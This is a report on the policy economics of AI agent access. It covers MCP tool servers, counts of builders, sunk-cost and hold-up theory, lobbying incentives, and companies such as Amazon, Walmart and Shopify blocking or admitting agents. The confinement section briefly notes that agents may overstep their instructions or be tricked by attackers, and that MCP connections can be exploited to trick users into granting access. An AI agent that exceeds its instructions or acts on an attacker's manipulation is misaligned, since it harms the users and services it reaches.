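# Tool builders and software vendors as opponents of limits on AI agent access

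## What do AI agents connect to, who builds the connections, and who can cut them?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software. Thousands of companies and individuals have built the software that connects agents to outside data, accounts and services, and much of that work loses its value if agents lose their access. Are these builders a constituency (a group with a shared stake in a policy and some ability to defend that stake) strong enough to block or weaken rules that limit what agents may reach? The answer depends on how agents connect to outside services, because the route determines who relies on whom.

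### From a request to a changed booking

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and the passenger asks an AI assistant for a seat on a later one. The assistant is an application built around a language model, which by itself produces only text. The model can write out the steps for rebooking, but the passenger has to carry them out.

A tool server, a program that offers an AI agent a set of actions or data, changes that. A travel company's server might offer one tool that searches for flights and another that changes a booking. *DADL* (2026), a paper on how companies describe their tools to agents, explains the exchange. The application requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and a precise input format for each. It gives the model this list along with the user's request. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in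 the details, such as the route and date for a flight search. The application passes the call to the server, though some products require the user's approval first.

The server then usually reaches the airline through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program uses another, and presents a credential to show that the passenger has authorised the request. Once the model receives the available flights from the airline's system, it writes another call to change the booking. One request often sets off several calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), from the industry body that oversees the main standard for these connections, gives the example of an agent that prepares for a meeting by checking a calendar, searching Slack messages and emails, and reading documents in Google Drive.

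An agent with a browser does not need a tool server for the airline. It can open the airline's website and click through the pages as a person would, unless the airline blocks it, as Delta does. This kind of access is growing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,000 published tools, found that tools for taking actions, as opposed to reading or reasoning, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

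So far, the typical customer is closer to a programmer who has an agent deploy code and read the error logs than to the airline passenger. In the same analysis, tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of those published and 90% of use.

### One protocol for many products

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is the open standard AI applications use to connect to tool servers. It specifies the format of the messages exchanged when an application finds out what a server offers, calls a tool and gets the result. It leaves much else to each server's builder, including, as *DADL* notes, checking who is calling and what they may do.

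A shared protocol is attractive because it reduces the number of connections developers have to build. If five AI products each needed a separate connector for each of 4,000 services, developers would have to write 20,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each service needs one server and each product needs one client (the part of the application that talks to servers), for a total of 4,005 pieces of software. David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, says in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* that the aim was to spare developers "custom integrations for every system". ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the programming tool Cursor had adopted the protocol by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

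Supporting several AI products protects a tool builder only against being cut off by one of them. A travel server that is removed from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can keep working in ChatGPT. But if the server depends on a single airline's API, it will stop working in every AI product when the airline closes that API.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the core of Linux and much other shared software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Those eight companies have the strongest position in it. Nalley (2026) writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that each platinum member, the top tier, appoints one person to the technical committee, and that platinum members chair the working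 groups. David Nalley chairs the governing board and works for Amazon Web Services. MCP's maintainers still run the protocol. Smaller tool builders can join and take part, but AI developers and large technology firms hold the top seats.

The foundation had 146 members in February 2026 and 305 by 22 October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Organisations join a standards body to influence the standard, and some of them want a stricter one, so the membership count does not measure opposition to restriction. The new members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed in February included JPMorgan Chase, a bank that blocks agents from its customers' accounts, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The October list included the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

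### How many builders are there?

Most of the large figures in circulation don't measure the number of builders. In December 2025, Anthropic reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript MCP software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build servers and clients. By September 2026, the Linux Foundation put the monthly total for all the main kits at nearly half a billion. But automated build systems download the same file again and again. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* divides 67 million server downloads in April 2026 by some 50 million programmers worldwide and arrives at more than one server per programmer per month, a result that holds only if a person made every download.

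Tool calls are a better guide to usage. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, but it does not give the January figure.

Catalogues of connectable apps are the closest measure of what an ordinary customer can reach. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, can connect to about 4,000 apps, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent*. Pplware's *Claude ganha uma “App Store” com mais de 2.000 plugins* reports more than 2,000 connectors and plugins in Anthropic's Claude Marketplace, where a plugin may bundle several tools. Adding the two figures would probably count popular services twice.

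Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, and Nordic APIs cites two directories with over 21,000 and over 23,000 entries. Directories differ in what they list. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three and found only 862 servers listed in all of them. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries and found that 49.1% were valid. The rest were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) gathered about 3,900 servers and had 515 left after discarding those it could not deploy.

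The gap is even wider in internet scans. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of 21,000 MCP-related addresses in May 2026, while its own scans in July confirmed about 640 active servers. The paper treats 640 as a conservative lower bound, but the confirmed count fell by more than a third between two scans within 72 hours, which would be unusual for established commercial services.

Public counts also leave out tools that companies build for themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an internal system at Uber that automatically turns the company's service endpoints into MCP tools. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and its agents run more than 60,000 times a week. Internal tools like these don't have to appear in a public directory, but a rule on agent access could still affect them.

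In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) made the most careful attempt to separate serious MCP projects from experiments. They searched GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code, and found 148,919 repositories (project folders) that matched MCP-related terms. They then removed those that were empty, inactive or apparently experimental, which left 33,319. The last filter required only three "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Of the 28,325 repositories they could classify, 6,777 belonged to organisations' accounts and 21,548 to individuals'.

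About a quarter of the better public projects are published under an organisation's name. This is a rough proxy for commercial ownership, since employees also publish work under their own names and an organisation's account may belong to a few students. The number of repositories may also overstate the number of builders, because one builder can publish many. For example, one cluster of 310 repositories concerns compliance with the EU's AI Act. Nearly all of them appeared after the start of 2026, and the cluster's most typical words include what looks like the name of a single maker.

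In another sample, of 1,400 servers, the research firm Bloomberry found that 70% came from companies that sell to other businesses, according to Nordic APIs. The owners of those servers appear to host them online, whereas GitHub also holds code that anyone can copy and run at home. Both results can be right, since hobbyists outnumber the companies but the companies run more of what customers connect to.

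The Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *Model Context Protocol*, credits MCP with 15,976 contributors from 2,996 organisations, but these figures are too weak to measure the constituency. The page dates the first commit, the earliest recorded change to the code, to July 2019, more than five years before MCP existed, and does not explain why. If the count includes an older project, it also includes people who never worked on MCP, and the figure of 2,996 organisations is too high.

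Many of the servers are also simple, which suggests that their makers have invested little money in them. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official servers in which 92% of the tools did little more than pass a request on to an existing API. *DADL* reports that the same research group built a program that generates servers from an API's documentation, and 94.2% of the generated servers worked after automatic repair. *How are AI agents used?* finds that the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A company that spent little on a wrapper may still care a great deal about agent access because of the business behind the API and the customers who arrive through it.

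The builders depend on a much smaller number of AI products. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a collection of 8,060 servers and 341 clients, or about 24 servers per client. A handful of those clients have most of the users.

### Who can cut the connection?

The AI developer controls the application's end of the connection and decides which servers its product will list or load. In September 2026, Anthropic opened a portal for builders who want their tools listed in Claude's directory. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal*, every version of a plugin goes through automatic checks and a security scan, and a person reviews each new plugin listing. Connectors need only pass the automatic checks to appear with a "Community" label. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project's own blog, announced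 a public registry of servers that anyone can use to build a directory. A server removed from Claude's directory is therefore harder to find, but other directories can still list it.

Safety and security are the obvious reasons for an AI developer to refuse a tool. Another is space, because tool descriptions take up part of the text that a model can handle at once. Nordic APIs mentions a programmer whose tool definitions filled 16.3% of that space before any conversation began. An AI developer may also refuse a tool that competes with its own products. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, reports that OpenAI opened ChatGPT to full apps from outside developers on the same day that it announced its own programs for documents, slides and spreadsheets. A start-up with a rival slide editor now depends on a competitor for access to ChatGPT.

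The service owner, at the other end of the connection, is the company whose website, accounts or data an agent is trying to use. It can revoke credentials, raise the price of its API or block automated browsers. A bank may do this because it fears fraud, and a retailer because agents do not look at advertisements. Losing access to the service is more dangerous for a tool builder than losing access to one AI product, because the tool builder's server then fails in every AI product at once.

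Governments can act on either end of a connection or on whoever builds it. A law could, for example, require a person to approve every payment or bar agents from hospital systems. The most likely motives for such limits are public safety and national security. A competition authority might instead order a service owner to let agents in.

Confinement here means limiting agent access to prevent harm by the AI system or through it. An agent can cause harm by overstepping its instructions, or an attacker can trick it into causing harm. MCP gives some reason to worry about the second case. Nalley explains that developers traditionally register an application with a service in advance, whereas MCP has to connect clients and servers with no prior relationship, and attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. A retailer that blocks agents to protect its advertising income also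 restricts their access, but that is not confinement. The technical block can be identical, and a company with a commercial motive has a strong incentive to cite security.

Agents can also be confined to different degrees. Workato, which sells connections between business programs, gave its 1,000 employees access to Claude and saw 150 to 200 chats a day. After it added tool servers that could read company data but not change it, the number rose to around 1,000, according to Nordic APIs. Workato sells such servers, but its example shows that a tool builder can still have a product people use when agents are tightly limited in what they may do.

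Agent access, the systems that an agent is able and allowed to reach and act on, can change independently of model access, which concerns who may use a given AI model and on what terms. Shipper reports that in September 2026 OpenAI began letting subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance inside other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners. This widened model access but did not by itself give any agent access to anyone's bank account. A government that delays the release of a new model restricts model access but leaves existing connectors working. A ban on agents making purchases would restrict agent access instead. Everyone could still use the model, but the builder of a shopping connector would have nothing left to sell.

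## Why does money already spent make builders resist a restriction?

A tool builder has more to lose from a limit on agent access once it has paid for its connector, so it will fight the limit harder. In a hypothetical case, a small software firm is considering spending $400,000 to build a connector that lets AI agents place orders with wholesale suppliers. The connector would earn $300,000 a year, after running costs, for three years, after which the firm expects it to be obsolete. If the government barred agents from placing orders, the firm could turn the code into an ordering program for human buyers and earn $60,000 a year instead.

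Before the firm builds the connector, a rule that lets agents place orders is worth $500,000 to it, which is $900,000 in earnings minus the $400,000 cost of building, ignoring interest. After the firm has built it, the same rule is worth $720,000, which is the $900,000 minus the $180,000 the firm could get by redeploying the code. The $400,000 no longer counts because no rule will bring it back.

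The firm rightly ignores what it has already spent, so it isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of persisting with something only because it has already cost a lot. Access has become more valuable because the firm can now have the earnings without paying for the connector again. The increase of $220,000 is the part of the connector's cost that the firm could not recover by redeploying it. If the firm could recover the whole $400,000, the rule would be worth $500,000 on both dates.

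The stake also shrinks as the connector ages. With one year of useful life left, the firm would lose only $240,000 from a ban.

### Quasi-rents and hold-up

That $240,000 a year is a quasi-rent, the amount an asset earns in its present use beyond what it would earn in its next best use. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press as an example. A publisher pays the owner of an installed press $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would bring in $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is $3,000. If another publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, the first publisher can push the price down by almost $2,000 before the owner changes customers. Without another publisher there, it could push the price down by almost $3,000.

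The press owner in this example only breaks even. Running costs leave $4,000 of the $5,500 earned each day, and all of that goes to paying off the press. A business can therefore have a large quasi-rent to defend without making unusual profits.

Hold-up means worsening a partner's terms after the partner has made an investment it cannot move. Klein and colleagues used it to explain why companies often buy the assets they depend on instead of renting them. They built on earlier work by Oliver Williamson, whose book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) is another standard reference. In the case of the firm with the ordering connector, an AI developer might demand a share of each sale, or a supplier might start to charge for its API. The firm would complain but keep the connector running as long as it was left with more than $60,000 a year.

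Governments can hold up investors too. Fioretti, Iaria and colleagues (2026) studied a 1985 ruling by Norway's Supreme Court that retroactive changes to oil royalties were unconstitutional. Companies in Norway then adopted a major extraction technology sooner than companies in the United Kingdom, where the government had made no such commitment. Investors evidently consider the risk of a later rule change before they spend.

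A royalty increase transfers some of a builder's quasi-rent to the AI developer, whereas a ban on agent orders destroys it. The developer still wants the builder's connector to survive, so it will stop short of driving the builder out of business, but a regulator that thinks the connector is dangerous has no such reason to stop.

The risk of a ban won't necessarily keep a builder from investing either. If the firm in the example cares only about its average return, it will build unless it thinks the chance of an immediate ban is above 69%. At that chance, the expected loss from a ban (69% of $720,000) cancels the $500,000 profit. The firm may therefore build even if it thinks a ban is more likely than not, and it then has $720,000 to defend.

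### How a permissive rule gains defenders

*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995 working paper, published 1999) argues that the common explanation for why policies last, that their beneficiaries lobby to keep them, is incomplete. An industry strong enough to keep a subsidy should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so having had the subsidy must change the political contest over it.

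Their answer is that firms invest in response to the policy. In their model, a single firm chooses between two lines of business, A and B, in each of two periods, and pays a switching cost *s* whenever it moves. A government policy can make B the more profitable line. Write π<sub>A</sub> for the profit in A and π<sub>B</sub> for the profit in B when the policy is in force. At the start of the second period, the most the firm would pay for the policy is:

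- π<sub>B</sub> − *s* − π<sub>A</sub>, if it is still in A and would have to move to benefit;
- π<sub>B</sub> + *s* − π<sub>A</sub>, if it is already in B and would have to move out when the policy ended.

The gap is 2*s* because the firm has already paid to get in and would now also have to pay to get out. In the connector example the gap is smaller, because the firm pays nothing to abandon agent orders and recovers some value from the code.

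Coate and Morris assume that the politician who then decides on the policy cares about both the country's total wealth and the contribution the firm offers. The contribution needed to keep the policy is also lower once the firm has moved, because abolishing the policy would waste resources on moving back. If neither concern completely dominates, these differences can mean that the policy is in force in the second period only if it was in force in the first. The effect disappears when moving is free.

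A rival explanation from psychology is that people fight harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Coate and Morris don't deny this, but their mechanism makes a more definite prediction, that persistence should be greater where firms have sunk more money.

For AI agents, the policy is to set no limit on what agents may reach, and the move from A to B is a company's decision to build products for them. A restriction should then be easier to pass before companies have built the products it would affect. Coate and Morris also show that a temporary interruption can have lasting effects. In their example, an outside lender pays a government to suspend a subsidy for one period. The firm moves out of the subsidised business, and the subsidy does not return when the lender leaves. By the same reasoning, a two-year ban on purchases by agents could continue past its planned end, because few companies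 would have built shopping connectors in the meantime.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only the firm lobbies, as Coate and Morris acknowledge. They assume that citizens together lose more from the policy than the firm gains, but that each citizen loses too little to organise. If the citizens did organise and make offers of their own, the firm could not keep a policy that reduced total wealth. Agent access already has organised opponents, including companies that block agents from their own sites, so builders cannot count on lobbying unopposed. It is also far from certain that open access does more harm than good, and the mechanism would protect a useful freedom just as well as a harmful one.

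### Competition removes the profit but not the stake

A connector that returns $900,000 on a cost of $400,000 will attract imitators. If anyone can enter the market, builders will keep arriving until each connector's three-year earnings fall to $400,000. A firm without a connector would then gain nothing by building one, so it would pay nothing for a permissive rule. But a ban would still cost an existing builder $220,000, the difference between $400,000 in earnings and $180,000 from redeployment.

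| Invented example | Three-year earnings | Value of the permissive rule before building | Value after building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few competitors | $900,000 | $500,000 | $720,000 |
| Free entry | $400,000 | $0 | $220,000 |

*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) describes government programmes whose gains went to the companies present at the start. Everyone in the industry now earns only a normal return, so such a programme seems to help nobody, yet ending it would cause them large losses. Thin margins among tool builders would therefore be poor evidence that they will accept a restriction quietly.

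Free entry also affects when companies lobby. In the United States and Europe, the industries with the most trade protection, such as textiles, steel and shipbuilding, have been in decline for decades, even though growing industries have more money to spend on politicians. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) explains this pattern by who gets to keep the gains from lobbying.

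Suppose it costs $400,000 to enter the connector market, and competition has driven three-year earnings down to that amount. If the builders lobby successfully for a subsidy worth $100,000 per connector, newcomers will arrive and compete it away. But if a restriction has cut earnings to $250,000 and lobbying wins back $100,000, earnings rise only to $350,000, and newcomers stay out because they would still have to spend $400,000 to enter. The existing builders, whose entry costs are already sunk, keep the entire gain as long as earnings stay below $400,000.

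Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud reach this result in a model where demand for an industry's products rises and falls at random, and also when costs vary instead. The model has a second possible outcome, in which growing industries also lobby, but it leaves firms worse off when demand falls. Growing industries have even less reason to lobby if newcomers can enjoy the benefits for a while before contributing.

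The market for agent tools is growing, so the theory implies that builders will put little effort into winning new favours and much more into stopping a rule that would shrink their business. But their protection from competition depends on the cost of entering the market, which AI programming tools are lowering. If a rival could reproduce the connector for $200,000, free entry would drive earnings down to $200,000, and the existing builder would have only $20,000 left to defend.

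There is some direct evidence that companies behave as the theory predicts. Alt, Carlsen and colleagues (1999), in *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms*, studied Norwegian companies in the 1980s, when oil money had made subsidies available. They treated research intensity and workers' difficulty changing jobs as signs that a company's assets were hard to redeploy. Managers and worker representatives at such companies were more likely to approach parliament and government together, regardless of company size or exports. Egerod and Justesen (2022), in *Asset Specificity, Corporate Protection and Trade Policy*, found that policymakers in 19 jurisdictions gave more protection against cheap imports to companies whose assets were harder to redeploy.

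Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud mention less conclusive results from the United States. Falling demand was associated with higher lobbying spending where capital was hard to recover, but only in some versions of the analysis. All of this work concerns companies that wanted subsidies or protection from competition. Governments may be less willing to drop a safety rule than to grant such help.

### The free-rider problem

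A large stake is not enough to make a firm campaign against a restriction. Suppose the firm with the $720,000 connector could spend $50,000 on lawyers and meetings with officials to reduce the chance of a ban by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected return would be 0.1% of $720,000, or $720, so no sensible firm would spend the money.

If 3,000 firms each have the same amount at stake, the same $50,000 is worth $2.16 million to them together. Split equally, it would cost each firm less than $17 for an expected benefit of $720. But if the ban fails, every firm benefits, including those that paid nothing. A firm gets back less than 1.5 cents of each dollar it contributes, so every firm would rather let the others pay.

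This is the free-rider problem, which *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) made central to the study of interest groups. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson argued that members of a large group usually won't, even if they agree on the aim and how to achieve it. As the group grows, each member receives a smaller share of the benefit and the members become harder to organise.

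The outcome depends on both the number of members and how the stakes are distributed among them. Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay the whole cost alone. In the example, that member would be a company with more than $50 million at stake, about 70 times as much as one of the small builders. Such a company would pay for the campaign, and 3,000 small firms would benefit without paying. Olson describes this as a surprising tendency for small members to exploit large ones.

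A dozen mid-sized companies with $5 million each at stake could also manage it. None of them would spend $50,000 to gain $5,000, but if they split the bill, each would pay about $4,200. In a group this small, the others would notice if one stopped paying. Olson calls such groups "intermediate" and says they may or may not succeed. The 3,000 small builders on their own are a "latent" group, which will not act unless each member gets a separate reason to contribute.

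Trade associations give people reasons to join by offering services. Olson's best-known case is the American Medical Association, which offered doctors help against malpractice suits and journals they needed for their work. Doctors joined for these services, and their dues gave the association its political power as a by-product. Business associations have offered trade statistics, credit references, debt collection and technical advice. An association of tool builders could offer training, conferences or shared security testing, and use part of the income to oppose restrictions.

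Many trade associations are also small enough to need less of this help. Olson cites figures for 421 associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He also cites an estimate that in almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50% of the cost. Relying on a few large members is an effective way to organise an industry, but it lets those members choose the association's causes. If a restriction would hurt small builders but not the biggest contributors, the association may never oppose it.

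Olson's conclusion is a little too bleak for some situations. Coate and Morris extend their model to many firms and suppose that a politician will keep the policy if total contributions reach a certain amount. Each firm's payment can then be decisive, because the effort fails without it. The firms may still all hold back, but they may also together pay exactly what is needed, with no association to compel them. Lobbying over a technical rule seldom has such a clear threshold. It is closer to the case where each extra dollar slightly changes the odds, and in that case firms are strongly tempted to let others pay.

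### What builders do when a platform can change the terms

Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, applies the theory of hold-up to AI agents directly. The model has a platform that hosts agents or sends them work, and a number of outside developers who invest in making their agents useful there. Their investment includes connections to tools, testing, procedures for handling exceptions and a record of completed tasks. With *N* developers, each of whom invests an amount *e*<sub>i</sub>, the total revenue is:

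*Y* = *F*(*e*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *F*(*e*<sub>N</sub>) + *G*(*e*<sub>1</sub> + … + *e*<sub>N</sub>)

*F* is the revenue that each developer's work brings in directly. *G* is the additional value of tasks that need several agents. For example, a payment agent may earn little by itself, but agents that could previously only recommend products can use it to complete a purchase.

The platform first chooses portability, *p*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of their accumulated record developers may take to a competing platform. Developers then invest, and the platform sets its fees only after that. It can't credibly fix them in advance, because computing costs change and an agent may turn out to be unsafe. Because the investment is sunk by then, the platform raises its fees until each developer would do just as well by leaving.

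A developer therefore keeps only what its investment would earn elsewhere, *r*(*p*) for each unit. Xie assumes that investing an amount *e* costs *ce*²/2, so each further unit costs *ce*. The developer stops investing when the cost of another unit equals what it will keep, which gives:

*e* = *r*(*p*)/*c*

*F* and *G* do not appear in this expression. The developer invests only according to what it could take elsewhere, however valuable the work is to the platform and its users. It therefore invests too little, even in a version of the model where developers have some bargaining power.

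In Xie's numerical example, *r*(*p*) = 0.8 + 2*p* and *c* = 4. The 0.8 represents what a developer can use elsewhere without the platform's permission, such as its code, skills and own customers. Each developer invests 0.2 units with no portability and 0.7 units with full portability.

A platform may increase its profit by offering some portability, which lets developers leave more easily, if the additional investment is worth more than the costs. These costs include the larger share that developers keep, business lost to competitors and harm from records that nobody can verify. The best level of portability for the platform can be none, partial or full, depending on these amounts. In one version of the illustration, it is 0.42, which roughly doubles investment compared with a closed platform. The developers benefit only if the competing platform accepts the records they bring.

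Xie models developers' investment but includes no government or lobbying, so developers who fear worse terms can only build less. The model's political implications are therefore indirect. Fear of hold-up keeps investment low, which leaves builders with less to defend. Portability encourages them to invest more. It makes them less dependent on any one platform, but the larger investment gives them more to lose from a rule that covers every platform.

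### Does a standard connector leave its builder with much to lose?

The best objection to applying this argument to tool builders is that their assets are hardly specific to any one AI product. A standard connector is cheap to build, and MCP lets its builder survive being dropped by any single product. Builders have put little money into any one relationship, so they should have little quasi-rent to lose and not much reason to fight a restriction.

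With free entry, a builder's stake cannot exceed what it spent on the connector. If 3,000 builders each spent $4,000 instead of $400,000, they have at most $12 million at stake in total. Cutting the chance of a ban by 0.1 percentage points is then worth at most $12,000 to the whole group, so the $50,000 campaign would lose money even if they were perfectly organised. Many published tool servers are simple and cheap to build, so the thousands of entries in public directories are a poor guide to how much resistance a restriction would meet.

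When a cheap connector is part of a larger business, the builder may have spent far more on testing, permissions and winning customers than on the code. Some of that spending is tied to one AI product. Xie points out that MCP lets different systems understand the same request but does not transfer a reputation or a user's permission to move the agent's stored memory. A builder that moves to another AI product may have to earn its customers' trust again.

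The point about working with many AI products is much weaker, because it applies only when a single AI developer imposes the restriction. Suppose the ordering connector earns its $300,000 a year in equal parts through three AI products. If one AI developer drops it, the firm loses at most $100,000 a year, and less if some customers switch to another of the products. It still earns far more than the $60,000 it could make by redeploying the code. But if a law bars all agents from placing orders, the firm loses $240,000 a year even after redeploying the code, the same as if it had built for only one product.

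In the printing-press example, the second publisher protects the owner by offering somewhere else to sell. Competing AI products protect a tool builder in the same way, but a general ban on agents placing orders applies to all of them at once. Although the connector is not tied to Claude or ChatGPT, it is useful only where such orders are allowed, so switching platforms does not help. A foreign market is the closest equivalent to a second publisher, because a builder with most of its customers in countries without the ban has less to lose.

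A general rule also changes who is on the builder's side. When one AI developer cuts off a connector, the connector's builder faces a much larger company, and competing AI developers may be glad to take the customers. A law that cuts off every connector of that kind makes the AI developers lose business too. Any one of them with more than $50 million at stake would have reason to pay for the whole campaign in the example, and the small builders would not need to organise.

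## Which companies want AI agents let in, and which want them kept out?

A law that stopped agents from buying anything would hurt AI developers and small builders, but the software industry would not unite against it. Amazon itself has interests on both sides. Its cloud division supports the foundation that oversees MCP, while its retail business blocks other companies' agents from its store.

A company's attitude to outside agents depends mainly on how it makes money, and on whether an agent would bring it customers or come between it and the customers it has. Individual companies differ, but the usual interests are these:

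| Type of company | What it gains when agents get in | What it may lose | Access it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent start-ups | A product that can finish its tasks | Their lead over competitors that also get in | Any site the user can use |
| Tool-server publishers | Customers who arrive through AI products | Business to agents that use a browser and need no connector | Official connectors |
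| Business-software firms | Heavier use of their software | Control of stored data, sales of their own AI tools | Their own API, on their own terms |
| Retailers | Orders | Advertising income, direct contact with shoppers | Chosen partners, their own checkout |
| Banks | A convenience for customers | Cheap deposits, money lost to fraud | Reading balances but not moving money |
| Airlines | Bookings | The chance to sell extras | Sellers under contract |
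| Publishers | Readers sent by AI products | Advertising views, subscriptions | Paid or licensed access |
| Security vendors | More traffic to screen | Sales, if services stop checking for agents | Agents that identify themselves |

### Agent start-ups and connector builders

Perplexity, an AI search company, and Instinct, which makes a personal agent, have both built products whose value depends on websites they do not own. Perplexity bought the browser maker Sidekick and assigned nearly 100 people to Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. This was its largest team on a single project up to then, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Instinct raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion, before its product was public, according to Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense*.

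That dependence became obvious in the autumn. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, describes users of Instinct, OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok whose agents stopped working on sites such as Amtrak and Cars.com. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, told The Verge that such blocks leave agents with fewer useful things to do.

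Tool-server publishers have more mixed interests. Browser agents don't need connectors, so blocking them can send business to companies that make connectors. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, blocks agents that log in to its customers' accounts but is developing MCP connections through which outside agents could read balances and do research, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Those connections might benefit the maker of a portfolio-analysis tool but would not help the maker of a trading tool, because Schwab does not intend to let agents start transactions through them.

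Many tool servers also come from the companies whose services they give agents access to. Such a company can publish a tool server and still restrict browser agents, so a directory listing alone would be a poor reason to count it as an opponent of restriction.

### Amazon turns Muse away and Walmart invites it in

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and book appointments, on 8 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit, that the agent did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' passwords.

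Meta has said that its agent, Muse, can use a stored password without seeing it. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Muse also asks the user before taking a sensitive action, and a second system called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online. These precautions address theft and mistakes, but they don't help Amazon tell whether a customer or an agent is reading an order history.

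Amazon also has a large commercial reason to keep agents out. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI's ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) points out that the company earns roughly $56 billion a year from advertising, which depends on people browsing its pages. Blocking agents costs Amazon little for now because consumers mostly use them to research products. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) notes that this could change if people start buying through agents, which could take their orders to other shops.

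Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, purchases goods from other brands' websites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. For its own store, however, Amazon wants other companies, including Meta, to get permission before they send agents. A spokesperson compared outside agents to food delivery apps that sign up restaurants.

Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, unlike Amazon, signed agreements that let Muse shop on their sites, according to Infobae's account of The Verge's reporting. When Amazon turns an agent away, its competitors have a chance to win the order.

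Shopify, whose software runs many smaller brands' online shops, also lets agents into its network, with conditions. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* reports that Shopify's 2025 policy required a human review step for agents that buy on someone's behalf and told developers to build in Shopify's checkout. Its current tools let a compatible browser agent submit an order once the buyer confirms, and hand control back to the buyer for any login check. These conditions protect shoppers and keep the sale inside Shopify's system. eBay bans buying agents unless it has given permission.

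Companies sometimes block AI agents they mean to allow. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* gives two examples. Walmart's tests to check that visitors are human have interrupted Muse, which Walmart says it did not intend, and the property site Zillow admits that its defences sometimes catch agents it allows. A list of sites where agents fail therefore overstates how many companies have decided to exclude them.

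### Airlines, publishers and the companies that screen traffic

Delta may be one of the uncertain cases. Infobae, following The Verge, reports that the airline prevents agents from booking tickets. But according to Engadget, Delta told TechCrunch only that it has no integration for outside agents to book through its website, and did not confirm that it deliberately blocks particular agents. Airlines have long sold seats through online travel agencies under contract, so an airline that refuses uninvited agents may still be happy for other companies to sell its tickets. If an uninvited agent made the booking, the airline would lose some control over the sale, including the chance to offer a better seat or a checked bag.

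Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, told TechCrunch that it admits only agents whose developers pay for its data. This restriction is purely commercial, because the fee compensates Yelp for lost visitors and does nothing to make an agent safer.

News publishers worry about the same loss of visitors, and about agents that get past paywalls. News/Media Alliance, a trade association for publishers, says that account registration and paywalls support both subscriptions and advertising by ensuring that the reader is human. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, has made it easier for websites to keep agents out. Since 15 September 2026, its default settings for websites new to its service have allowed search crawlers but blocked agents and AI training bots on pages with advertisements, though website owners can change this. A default that applies to pages with advertisements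 is better suited to protecting advertising income than to keeping bots from overloading the internet, a purpose Cloudflare has given for its controls on AI crawlers.

Cloudflare also supports the foundation behind MCP, and the combination makes commercial sense. Arkose Labs, a security vendor, sorts agents by whether they disclose what they are. Companies in this business do best when their customers want to admit some agents and reject others. If all services let every agent in, they would have less need to buy tools that tell agents apart.

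### Banks let agents look but not touch

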